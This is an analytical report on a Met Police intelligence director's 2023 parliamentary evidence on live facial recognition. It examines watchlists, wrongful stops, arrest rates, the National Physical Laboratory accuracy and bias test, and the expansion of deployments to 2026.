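# Lindsey Chiswick's 2023 evidence to MPs on police live facial recognition

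## The hearing, and the deployments in Camden and at the coronation

Live facial recognition (LFR) software takes seconds to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of face images chosen by police. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary operations since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. On 24 May 2023 Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, defended it before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs inquiring into the governance of artificial intelligence. The questions focused on the Met's recent deployments in Camden and at the coronation of King Charles III, a wrongful stop near Oxford Circus, a laboratory test of the software, and *Bridges*, the 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that South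 Wales Police had used LFR unlawfully.

Chiswick, who had run the Met's intelligence work since September 2018, spoke both in that role and as national lead for facial recognition at the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces. Tony Mansfield sat beside her. He was principal research scientist at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which had recently tested the software. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), also records a second panel, with Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, and Marion Oswald, a lawyer at the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University who chaired a police data ethics committee in the West Midlands. No witness came from South Wales Police, although that force had co-sponsored the NPL test and had been the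 defendant in *Bridges*. The MPs heard one remark about the force's current practice, from Chiswick, who understood that its latest deployment had been at a concert.

Computer Weekly's article on the hearing, *Met Police director of intelligence defends facial recognition*, cited reports that the policing minister, Chris Philp, had been pressing in closed meetings for a national rollout of the technology.

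### How the software finds a face

Before a deployment, the software reduces the face in each watchlist image to a set of measurements. Mansfield explained that the developers use machine learning to find the features that best tell one face from another. When a person walks into the camera's view, the software measures their face in the same way and compares it with every entry on the list, producing a similarity score each time. A watchlist of 9,000 therefore means 9,000 comparisons for each passer-by.

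Police set a face-match threshold, the score above which the system alerts officers that a passing face may belong to someone on the list. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. After an alert, a nearby officer receives both pictures on a phone and decides whether to approach the person. The Met buys the algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, and Chiswick told the committee that the algorithm does not keep learning from the faces it scans in the street.

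She distinguished LFR from two other kinds of search. In a retrospective search, police take an image from a past event and look for the same face in stored pictures. The Met did this through the Home Office's police national database and was buying its own system. In an officer-initiated search, an officer photographs a suspect with a phone and compares the picture with a set of images on the spot. Both start with one person in whom police already have an interest, whereas LFR scans everyone who walks past the camera, which is why it drew most of the committee's questions. In February 2026 the Met still stated on its website that it did not use officer-initiated searches, as London Assembly (2026) noted, though a trial of handheld devices was on the way.

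### A deployment, from the intelligence case to deletion

Chiswick said every deployment starts from an intelligence case, a written reason for putting cameras in one place at one time. For Camden, she cited gang crime and knife-enabled robbery, a shooting near a church in Euston that January, and violence against women and girls around the area's bars and clubs. At the coronation, the reason was public safety, because the Met had intelligence that "fixated individuals", a police term for people with an obsessive interest in a public figure, planned to attend and might do harm.

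Staff then use the intelligence case to draw up the watchlist. They choose categories of crime, such as robbery, and add people wanted for those offences or on court warrants who are likely to be nearby. Chiswick said that a suspect from Newcastle, for example, would not qualify in Camden. The Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe asked why the Met did not load everyone it was looking for. She replied that the software could cope and that the limit came from the law after *Bridges*.

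These lists were nevertheless long. A typical one held 8,000 or 9,000 images, and the one for the coronation held just over 10,000. Chiswick explained that once the fixated individuals had justified the cameras, the Met could add people wanted for other offences if it had intelligence that they were in the wider area. She did not say how many of the 10,000 fell into each group. She called the lists "bespoke". That is fair as to place and date, but she also told the Labour MP Dawn Butler that the Met selects people by type of crime and not by name, which makes a list much broader than a briefing sheet of known targets.

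A superintendent signs off the plan on a form that sets out the intelligence case and the watchlist categories. More intrusive choices need approval at other levels, and Chiswick mentioned children and people with disabilities as groups that need extra thought. If officers want to add a face during the operation, the superintendent or the commander in overall charge must agree. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, was less worried about the official list than about misuse by staff, and asked what would stop one of them from adding a picture of an ex-girlfriend. Chiswick replied that an engineer uploads the images and the superintendent is responsible for the engineer. Fletcher ran out of time and asked for the checking process to be clarified afterwards.

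On the day of a deployment, the Met puts up signs and usually announces it on social media. Butler objected that the camera has already caught people's faces by the time they reach the sign. Chiswick said that the signs stand ahead of the camera's short field of view, and that she had watched many people turn round, which was "absolutely fine". Butler also raised the case of a person who covered their face to avoid the cameras and was fined £90, which Chiswick did not address directly.

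The cameras sent footage only to computers in a van. Chiswick called this a closed loop, with no link to other CCTV and no store of passing faces. The software pixelated everyone on the operators' screen and immediately and permanently deleted the image of anyone who did not match the watchlist. The Met could keep a match for 31 days, or longer if a court case required it, and it deleted the watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment. Chiswick said that the Met does "not collect data" on a deployment. That is true of what remains afterwards but generous as a description of the deployment itself, because the software has to take biometric measurements of every face before it can discard any of them.

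Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether any outside body audited the deletion. Chiswick invited anyone to come and look, and listed the bodies with some oversight, among them the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime and the Information Commissioner's Office. When Stringer pressed her on whether anybody goes in and checks, she pointed to the NPL test. But in that test Mansfield's team treated the algorithm as a black box and measured how accurately it recognises faces, which is not evidence about what a van's computers erase at the end of a shift.

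Deleting the watchlist also does not delete the pictures used to make it. Most are custody photographs, which police take after an arrest. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police were keeping such images unlawfully. The biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, had raised the continuing problem with another parliamentary committee three months before the hearing. Computer Weekly pointed out that nobody brought it up with Chiswick.

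### Four alerts, two arrests and no baseline

According to Chiswick's figures, the Met had sent out LFR vans six times in 2023, three times at the coronation and the others in Camden and Islington. The system had raised four alerts, two of them at the coronation, and all four were true. Officers made two arrests. In the other two cases they had the right person but decided that no arrest was necessary.

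Chiswick did not say how many people had walked past the cameras. Computer Weekly took an estimate of roughly 84,600 faces from the Met's deployment record, or one arrest for every 42,300. The first six deployments of 2022 had produced eight arrests from about 144,000 faces, a higher rate, but with so few arrests, a single deployment could reverse the comparison.

When Stringer asked about operational benefits, Chiswick read out a list of "significant arrests": conspiracy to supply class A drugs, possession with intent to supply, assault on emergency workers, grievous bodily harm, and an escaped prisoner. The two arrests in 2023 could hardly have covered all of these, and Computer Weekly matched the offences to the 2022 deployments. The Home Office had been justifying LFR by its role against murder, rape, child sexual exploitation and terrorism, but in January 2023 the Met told the magazine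 that LFR had led to no arrests for any of those crimes.

Stringer then said that police arrest people all the time, and asked whether the Met could show more arrests and convictions than there would have been without the cameras. Chiswick answered that more arrests were not really the point. She called LFR a "precision-based, community crime-fighting tool" for finding a needle in a haystack, and said the people it had found would otherwise still be at large. When Stringer asked again, she said that the Met was looking at other ways to evaluate the benefits and that that year's arrests had not yet gone through the courts. She offered to give the committee the arrest figures later.

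Her answer assumes that LFR adds to what ordinary policing achieves, which is what Stringer wanted measured. Even without LFR, some wanted people turn themselves in, and police catch others at home or at a traffic stop. To know what LFR adds, the Met would have to compare the people on its watchlists with similar wanted people it sought by ordinary means, and compare the officer hours each method took, but Chiswick presented no such comparison.

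Chiswick also defended the cameras as a deterrent. The Met had publicised them before the coronation to keep troublemakers away, and in Camden, where she had gone to watch a deployment, shopkeepers told officers they were pleased with the effect on crime. Deterrence is plausible and would explain a low number of alerts, because people who stay away never pass the camera, but a useless system would also produce few alerts. LFR was usually one part of a larger operation that put extra officers on the same streets, so the effect the shopkeepers described may have been due to those officers.

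### Every camera in London, and the football

Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether the closed loop was a choice or a technical limit, and whether the Met could connect a watchlist to all of London's CCTV. Chiswick thought this was "probably" possible but said that the law stood in the way, since each use needs its own justification. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, asked about using every camera in the capital to find one very dangerous escaped criminal. She did not rule it out, but said police would have to start from necessity and proportionality each time and weigh the intrusion against the likelihood of finding the person. Bell observed that police already search for cars this way, through number-plate cameras. Chiswick replied that a face is a biometric and more sensitive than a number plate. Metcalfe returned to the idea of a city-wide system at the end of Chiswick's evidence,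 and Chiswick again called it technically feasible and said it would depend on public consent.

The Met had not used LFR at a football match, but Chiswick could see a use for it in enforcing football banning orders, which keep known offenders away from games. She also suggested that clubs might one day own and run their own systems. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative and former sports minister, asked who would pay. Chiswick did not know, but said that the equipment was already paid for and that the real cost was the officers deployed with it.

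Butler found it odd that the Met had never used the cameras at a football match, since violence against women and girls had helped to justify the Camden deployment and such violence rises around matches. Chiswick first said that none of the Camden reasoning applied to football, but a few minutes later she conceded that Butler was right and promised to think about it. The exchange showed how much discretion the intelligence case leaves to police, because it can explain why they went to one place without explaining why they passed over another with the same problem.

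Dense crowds were also a practical obstacle. Chiswick recalled that an early attempt at the Notting Hill Carnival had gone badly because there were too many faces, packed too closely. Crowds have since become less of a problem. At the 2025 Carnival, officers using LFR arrested 61 people over two days, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They also stopped 30 registered sex offenders, three of whom were in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were on the watchlist and the alerts were presumably correct, but officers found no breach. In these cases LFR served as a compliance check on people whom police were not seeking, a use that Chiswick had not described to the MPs in 2023.

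### From vans to lampposts

Chiswick told Metcalfe that the Met intended to use LFR more often, and it has. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. By then its LFR arrests had passed 1,400 in total, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned, which partly answers the second half of Stringer's question. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) gave a police figure of around 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024.

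The pace rose again in 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) counted 1.7 million scans in London from January to April, about twenty times the number in the 2023 deployments that Chiswick described, and reported that in May the Met took LFR to a protest for the first time. (Statewatch attributes only 44 arrests to those four months, which is very hard to reconcile with the Met's totals.)

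The larger change is in the equipment. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at either end of the high street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests over 24 operations, during which more than 470,000 people walked past. The rate in the headline implies about 100 hours of running time, or about four hours per operation. The cameras are switched on only during operations, when officers are present. Staff still build a watchlist for each operation, no more than 24 hours ahead, and delete it straight afterwards, as Chiswick described in 2023. But staff now monitor the fixed cameras remotely, so there is no longer a closed loop back to a van.

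Croydon also produced the closest thing yet to a baseline comparison. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. Chiswick, by now the Met's lead for LFR as well as the national one, presented this as evidence of the tool's power. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Met compared Croydon only with its own past, not with a similar area that lacked the cameras, so the drop could be part of a general fall in crime. The Met had also picked Croydon because crime there was high, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by better ones whatever police do. Another reason for the choice was that previous LFR deployments there had gone well, so LFR may already have been in use during the comparison period.

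Results elsewhere vary widely. In Westminster, which includes the West End, the Met made 147 arrests over 34 deployments in 2025 (Campbell-Lange, 2026, *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*). The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, spent £320,000 on a London trial that did not lead directly to any arrests and produced one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

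| Use of LFR | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, first six deployments of 2022 | about 144,000 | 8 | 18,000 | Computer Weekly |
| Met, six deployments of 2023 | about 84,600 | 2 | 42,300 | Computer Weekly |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 | Statewatch |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 | Metropolitan Police |
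| Met in Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | 6,800 | Campbell-Lange |
| Met fixed cameras, Croydon, 2025–26 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 | Metropolitan Police |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | none directly | – | Liang |

The Met now finds someone to arrest far more often than it did in 2023. Part of the reason may be who is on the list, since the force now counts offenders who breach court-imposed conditions as well as people who are wanted. But such breaches made up only 37 of the 173 arrests in Croydon, so they cannot explain most of the rise. Choosing busier crime hotspots may explain more of it. These ratios can't be used to answer Stringer, because they count arrests made with LFR but don't show how many would have happened without it.

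In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police promised fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by December, citing Croydon as the model (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, 2026). In Westminster, however, the Met had scanned about two and a half times as many faces for each arrest as in Croydon. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, put the number of new cameras at "dozens". The New West End Company, which represents local businesses, said it was exploring funding with the Met, which again raises Crouch's question about money.

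Accounts differ on how permanent the cameras will be. The Met said in June that it would move them as crime shifted and that none would be permanent in one location. In August the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wanted permanent cameras on Oxford Street as part of a plan to pedestrianise it, according to *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. On 23 October the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest also called the cameras permanent, in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Despite that headline, they were not due to start until December, and as of 5 December there was no confirmation that they were running.

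## The wrongful stop near Oxford Circus and the officer's decision

Dawn Butler's main example of the harm LFR can do was a stop near Oxford Circus in January 2022. She told Chiswick that officers had stopped a passer-by whom the system had matched to someone on the watchlist. The person showed identification to prove the match was wrong, but the officers still did further checks, including biometric ones, before letting them go. Butler asked why an innocent person had to supply more proof because the software had made a mistake. Chiswick did not have the details with her and offered to provide them later. Mansfield did not know the case.

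The inquiry's published correspondence contains no answer. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists only two letters, which the committee's chair and the Secretary of State exchanged in November 2023. If Chiswick wrote to the committee, her letter is not listed.

Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial recognition in Westminster* reports figures from the Met's own review of the operation. On 28 January 2022, a single van at Oxford Circus scanned 12,120 people against a watchlist of 9,756 images. It raised 11 alerts, one of which the Met classed as false. Officers made seven stops and four arrests.

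Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, saw four of the stops and thought two should not have happened. In one, a young black boy was misidentified. Carlo said four or five officers surrounded him, barked questions at him and took his fingerprints. This is probably Butler's case, since the place, month and biometric check match and the Met recorded only one false alert that day. Carlo blamed the other stop on out-of-date data. The software may well have recognised the right face in that case, and the Met would then count the alert as true even if police no longer had any reason to stop the person.

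Chiswick later described fingerprinting as ordinary procedure. In December 2023 a member of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked her what happens when officers stop the wrong person. She said that officers find out through identification measures, "whether a fingerprint or another check", and then let the person go. Chiswick treated fingerprinting, which Butler regarded as a second intrusion, as the way police correct a mistaken stop.

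### From an alert to a conversation

Chiswick's defence was that officers, not the software, decide whom to stop. She told the MPs that an alert is only a potential identification. An officer who thinks the two pictures on the phone show different people can ignore the alert. An officer who thinks they match goes over and talks to the person, but does not immediately arrest them.

Paul Roberts, head of strategy at NEC Software Solutions, told the Lords committee that officers in the van see the two faces being compared on a larger screen, while officers in the street get the same information on a phone. Both also see the similarity score, so they can tell whether an alert has only just passed the threshold. Operators running retrospective searches have tools for measuring facial features, but in a live deployment there is no time for that before the person disappears into the crowd, so officers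 have to compare the faces by eye.

A Met specialist briefs the officers immediately before every deployment, even those who had the same briefing two weeks earlier. The briefing covers how the equipment works, the officers' powers, how age and demographic differences affect the results, and their own unconscious bias. The specialist also reminds them to decide for themselves when a match arrives. Seven officers who travel with the vans have had much longer training in comparing faces. NEC trains the Met's trainers to use the product, and the Met adds its own policies.

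When Chiswick said officers were free to ignore an alert, Butler replied, "But that is on paper." Research from the University of Essex gives her some support. Researchers who watched the Met's early trials reported in 2019 that officers had a "presumption to intervene", meaning they tended to trust the system and approach the people it picked out. The Met told Computer Weekly that it had since given officers additional training.

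Marion Oswald, on the second panel, doubted that training was enough. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it is very difficult to decide what to do with a match without understanding the system's settings, its uncertainties and its risks of error and bias. The similarity score on the phone helps only partly, because it measures how alike two pictures are, and the officer needs to know how often alerts with that score are wrong. That also depends on the size of the watchlist and how many wanted people are in the crowd.

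Officers also have to be willing to overrule the system. Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald report in *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* that participants at an October 2023 workshop held by the Alan Turing Institute and the Met asked how confident an operator with doubts would feel about challenging it. The incentives favour a stop, because an officer who ignores a correct alert may let a dangerous person walk away, while one who acts on a false alert will usually lose a few minutes and have to apologise.

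### Where the 81 per cent came from

Butler put it to Chiswick that 81 per cent of the people LFR flagged were innocent. The figure comes from the Essex study, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's *Independent report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's trial of live facial recognition technology* (2019). They observed six trials and followed each alert to its outcome.

The analysis covered 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that eight had been matched correctly and 14 wrongly. The eight correct matches made up 19 per cent of the 42 alerts, and the remaining 81 per cent became the headline figure.

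It is too strong to call everyone in the 81 per cent "innocent", because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four they lost, and some of them may have been on the watchlist. A firmer figure is that 14 of the 22 stops, or 64 per cent, were wrong, which is still a very poor result. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, human review caught 16 errors and missed 14.

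The Met reported an error rate of only 0.1 per cent for its trials. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, written evidence to Parliament from September 2021, White, Towler and colleagues explained why the Essex researchers' rate was different. The Met divided its false alerts by everyone who walked past the camera, while the Essex researchers divided theirs by the number of alerts.

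The two methods give very different error rates for a deployment at Oxford Circus on 27 February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*. Big Brother Watch used the same deployment to criticise the Met's method. The system was wrong in 87.5 per cent of alerts, but for only about 0.08 per cent of faces scanned. The rate per face is the right one for a shopper wondering how likely the cameras are to pick them out by mistake, but it is almost useless to an officer looking at an alert, who needs to know the chance that this match is wrong.

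Chiswick told Butler that she did not recognise the 81 per cent figure, and pointed out that the Met's six deployments in 2023 had produced four true alerts and no false ones. Four alerts are a very small sample, but they are evidence against Butler's figure. If 81 per cent of alerts had still been false, the chance of four correct ones in a row would have been about one in 770. They are much weaker evidence against smaller error rates, because with one alert in five false, four correct ones in a row would occur about 40 per cent of the time.

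She also said that during each Met deployment, staff whose faces are on a separate "blue list" walk past the cameras about every 40 minutes. This tests whether the system still recognises people it should, but it doesn't measure how often the system would flag a stranger.

### How far the software has changed

By December 2023 Chiswick thought the Met was on its third algorithm update from NEC. She told the Lords committee that 19 deployments had led to 26 arrests and produced two false alerts. Mark Travis, temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police, said his force had scanned 819,943 people in the past year without an error.

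The Met has kept going back to Oxford Circus, so its results there can be compared over a longer period. Big Brother Watch's *36,420 individuals were scanned in a Live Facial Recognition trial* (2022) reported a deployment there in mid-2022 that produced a single alert, which was false. The latest results are in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers the year up to 16 October.

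| Deployments at Oxford Circus | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | The Independent |
| 28 January 2022 | 12,120 | 11 | 1 | Computer Weekly |
| July 2022 | 36,420 | 1 | 1 | Big Brother Watch |
| Four deployments in 2026 | about 152,000 | 38 | 0 | Metropolitan Police |

The watchlist grew from almost 7,300 images in 2020 to about 18,000 in 2026, which should have produced more false alerts if nothing else had changed. But some of the improvement may be due to a stricter face-match threshold. The Met used 0.64 throughout 2026, while the Turing workshop heard in 2023 that 0.6 was typical.

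The 2026 record for London includes 17 confirmed false alerts out of roughly 2,900, or 0.6 per cent. About 50 more are classed as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers never established who the person was. If all of those were false, the share would still be only a little over 2 per cent. Butler's 81 per cent was a fair description of the early trials that the Essex researchers watched, but not of the system Chiswick was defending when Butler used the figure.

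### What officers catch

Human review of alerts shows no comparable improvement. In February 2020, officers questioned five of the seven people the software had wrongly flagged at Oxford Circus. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* noted that the Met's system raised 2,077 alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, ten of them false. Officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four.

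| False alerts | Number | Person not stopped | Person stopped or questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex study, 2019 (presumed and confirmed) | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and officers may have missed some people in the crowd rather than rejected the match, so the middle column probably makes their judgement look better than it was. Even so, about half or more of the people in each group dealt with police. Wrongful stops have become rarer per face scanned because the software raises fewer false alerts, and there is little sign that officers have become better at spotting them.

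Research on face matching gives a reason to expect this. People recognise friends and relatives easily, so they assume they are good with faces in general, but most are poor at telling whether two pictures show the same stranger. White and colleagues gave lists of eight possible matches to staff who used facial recognition in their daily work, and the staff made errors in half of their decisions. That task is harder than the Met's, in which an officer compares one face with one other. White's earlier experiment, *Passport officers' errors in face matching* (2014), is a closer parallel. Passport officers compared a photograph with the person in front of them. They accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students.

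The false matches that LFR software sends to an officer's phone will tend to be lookalikes, because the software has already searched thousands of pictures for a close resemblance. As the software improves, the few errors left may well be harder for a person to spot. The similarity score may not help either. White and colleagues warned that seeing one can bias people's judgement and lead to confident mistakes. People also make more errors with faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

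They proposed choosing reviewers who are naturally good at the task, since ability varies widely and training improves it little by comparison. They also found that combining several people's judgements with the software's gives the best accuracy. Chiswick described a great deal of training to both committees but did not mention testing officers' ability to match faces. A second opinion from the van would be a simple improvement, if officers could get it before the person had gone.

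The same research supports one of Chiswick's arguments. She asked the MPs to imagine an officer at Waterloo station trying to spot people in the crowd after seeing ten photographs at a briefing. If people struggle to compare two pictures side by side, they will do worse from memory, so LFR is very likely better than an officer alone at finding a face on the watchlist. This supports using the software to search, but it doesn't show that the officer can reliably check the software's matches.

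### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

The best-known wrongful stop since the hearing is that of Shaun Thompson in February 2024. He was on his way home from a shift with a community group that works against knife crime when officers stopped him outside London Bridge station and told him he was a wanted man. He said that they asked for his fingerprints, which he refused to give, and let him go only after about 30 minutes, when he showed them a photograph of his passport.

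Slashdot's *Facial Recognition Tech Mistook Me For Wanted Man*, a repost of an August 2025 BBC report, quoted Thompson calling the experience "stop and search on steroids". By then, he was challenging the Met in the High Court with help from Big Brother Watch, as Hackney Citizen's *Treating us all as suspects* reported. The Met responded that LFR was removing hundreds of dangerous offenders and that it was confident its use was lawful.

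Thompson's account raises doubts about Chiswick's description of human review. An officer could have rejected the match but did not, and in the conversation that was supposed to resolve the mistake, officers demanded more proof, much as they had in the Oxford Circus stop two years earlier. Thompson also refused the fingerprint check and was still able to leave, which suggests that officers could have settled his identity without it.

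False alerts had milder consequences in the Met's later figures. In the year to September 2025, the force arrested nobody because of a false alert, and officers spoke to each of the six people they wrongly stopped for less than five minutes, according to ADS Group's *Met report reveals LFR making capital safer*, a trade body's repost of the Met's announcement. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. For the 17 false alerts in 2026, the Met's deployment record does not show how many led to a stop or how long any stop lasted.

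## The National Physical Laboratory test of accuracy and bias

When MPs asked how accurate and fair the software was, Chiswick relied on a test that the Met and South Wales Police had commissioned from NPL with Home Office funding. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) examined NeoFace V4, the NEC algorithm both forces were using. The police published the results on 5 April 2023, seven weeks before the hearing.

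### Volunteers in the crowd

Mansfield's team recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them through agencies that supply acting extras. The under-18s were police cadets. In July and August 2022 the volunteers mingled with the public at five real deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned their badge's barcode after each pass, so the team knew who had been in view and when.

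The volunteers were not on the police watchlists. The team saved the footage and replayed it that autumn against its own lists. To test whether the software recognised the volunteers, the team used a list combining their photographs with about 178,000 custody images of other people. It then replayed the footage against the custody images alone, so that any alert on a volunteer had to be false. The team disregarded alerts on passers-by, whose identities nobody knew, and no officer reviewed the matches.

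These replays gave two measures of accuracy. The true-positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software recognises when they pass the camera. The false-positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. At a face-match threshold of 0.6, NeoFace's default, the software recognised listed volunteers on 89 per cent of about 4,000 passes. When the volunteers were off the list, it gave 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.3 per cent.

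A list of 178,000 is about 20 times longer than any the police had used. Mansfield chose it because false alerts are rare, and a longer list produces more of them to study. To estimate the rate for a typical Met list of 10,000 images, he divided the measured rate by 17.8 and got 0.017 per cent, or about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. For a list of 1,000, more typical of South Wales Police, the estimate was 1 in 60,000. This method assumes that each image adds the same small chance of a false match, which is reasonable while false alerts are rare.

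Earlier versions of NeoFace performed much worse. Using shorter lists, they recognised about 72 per cent of listed people and raised a false alert for 1 passer-by in 1,000. Mansfield's results at other thresholds show how many more listed people the system misses when police make it stricter.

| Face-match threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts with 10,000 images | Volunteers falsely matched (178,000 images) | Asian | Black | White |
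|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | below 1 in 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | below 1 in 25,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 1 in 7,000 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 1 in 6,000 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 1 in 3,700 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1 in 1,500 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The 89 per cent figure depended on adjusting the software to accept faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera. More importantly, the system could not reach 89 per cent without some false alerts. At a match threshold of 0.64, which produced no false alerts, it missed about one in five people on the watchlist.

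Even the 89 per cent may be too high an estimate for ordinary policing. The team photographed the volunteers within a day or two of filming them, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. It also asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. However, the saved video was compressed, which may have lowered the figure. The closest thing to a regular field check is the "blue list" test with police staff. Counting how often the system recognised them would give a rough true-positive rate for each site, but the Metropolitan Police deployment record for 2026 has no column for this.

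### Fourteen expected false alerts

The Met's 2023 deployments also allow a check on the false alert rate of 1 in 6,000. About 84,600 people passed the cameras, and the watchlists held roughly 8,000 to 10,000 images. At that rate, the system should have raised about 14 false alerts, or 11 if the watchlists held only 8,000 images. Chiswick reported none. If the expected number were 14, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. Counting false alerts as correct ones can't explain the gap either, because there were only four alerts in total.

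A higher threshold could explain it, but the evidence conflicts on which threshold the Met was using. In 2026 the Met used 0.64 at every deployment. But when it announced NPL's findings, it said the chance of a false match was 1 in 6,000 "at the setting we have been using it", according to Clapham Nub News' *Met Police to use live facial recognition cameras in crackdown on crime*. That suggests a threshold of 0.6, which the Turing workshop also heard was typical. The setting for April and May 2023 is unconfirmed.

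The police were running their own watchlists on the four London days when NPL collected its footage, so those days provide another check. NPL estimated the crowds at 125,000 people, so a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean about 21 false alerts. Big Brother Watch lists only two, out of seven alerts in total. At a threshold of 0.62, NPL's data would imply three or four false alerts over those days and two or three in the 2023 deployments, which is much closer to what happened. The Met was therefore probably running its cameras above 0.6, despite what its statement implied.

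NPL's estimate may also have been too high for a London crowd. It was based on seven people, all Asian or black, and these groups accounted for more than half of the passes in the test. Mansfield also estimated rates for a 10,000-image watchlist with the same ethnic mix as the Met's arrests. At 0.6, these were between 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 4,700 for black men, black women and Asian men, while white people and Asian women had no false matches. If the three affected groups made up a quarter of the 2023 crowds, the expected number of false alerts would fall from 14 to about five. Zero false alerts would still be unlikely with five expected, so crowd composition probably explains only part of the gap.

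### Rare errors, mostly wrong alerts

How far an officer can trust an alert depends on how many wanted people walk past, as well as on the false-positive rate. If *w* is the share of the crowd on the watchlist, *R* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then the share of alerts that are wrong is

*F*(1 − *w*) ÷ [*F*(1 − *w*) + *Rw*].

With NPL's figures at a threshold of 0.6, half of all alerts are wrong when about 1 passer-by in 5,300 is on the list, and most are wrong when wanted people are rarer than that. They were much rarer in the 2023 deployments, which produced four true alerts from 84,600 faces, or about one in 21,000. If the system had also raised the 14 false alerts that NPL's rate implied, 14 of its 18 alerts (78 per cent) would have been wrong, close to the 81 per cent that Butler had quoted.

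From January to mid-October 2026, the Met's cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces. They raised a true alert for roughly one face in 1,600, about 13 times as often as in 2023, and a confirmed false alert for about one in 270,000. The share of alerts that are wrong is therefore small both because the cameras now find wanted people more often and because the software makes fewer errors.

### Whom the software missed and whom it mistook

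Mansfield told the MPs that the software recognised people at a fairly constant rate across demographic groups. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised 91 per cent of Asian, 89 per cent of white and 86 per cent of black volunteers. It recognised 90 per cent of men and 87 per cent of women. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance.

The result for black women was borderline. The software recognised them on 83 per cent of passes, against 90 per cent for everyone else. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear 5.1 per cent of the time, just above Mansfield's 5 per cent cut-off for significance. This does not prove that the software treated black women equally. However, Mansfield compared many groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one of them was quite likely to come close to the cut-off by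 chance.

Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 93 per cent of volunteers over 42 but only 84 per cent of those under 21, and both results were significant. Height was part of the reason, because most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who attended on the busiest day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. On that day the software recognised 77 per cent of people under 170 cm and 91 per cent of taller people.

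False matches matter more than missed ones to the argument about discrimination, because a false match can send an officer towards somebody who has done nothing, whereas a missed match lets a wanted person walk on. They were also much harder to measure. At a threshold of 0.6, seven people were falsely matched, three black and four Asian, and Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance. Yet white volunteers made 45 per cent of the passes. If false matches had fallen on each group in proportion to its passes, the chance that none of the seven would be white was about 1.5 per cent. That calculation somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because it uses the most striking comparison, chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that the lack of a statistically significant imbalance is only weak reassurance.

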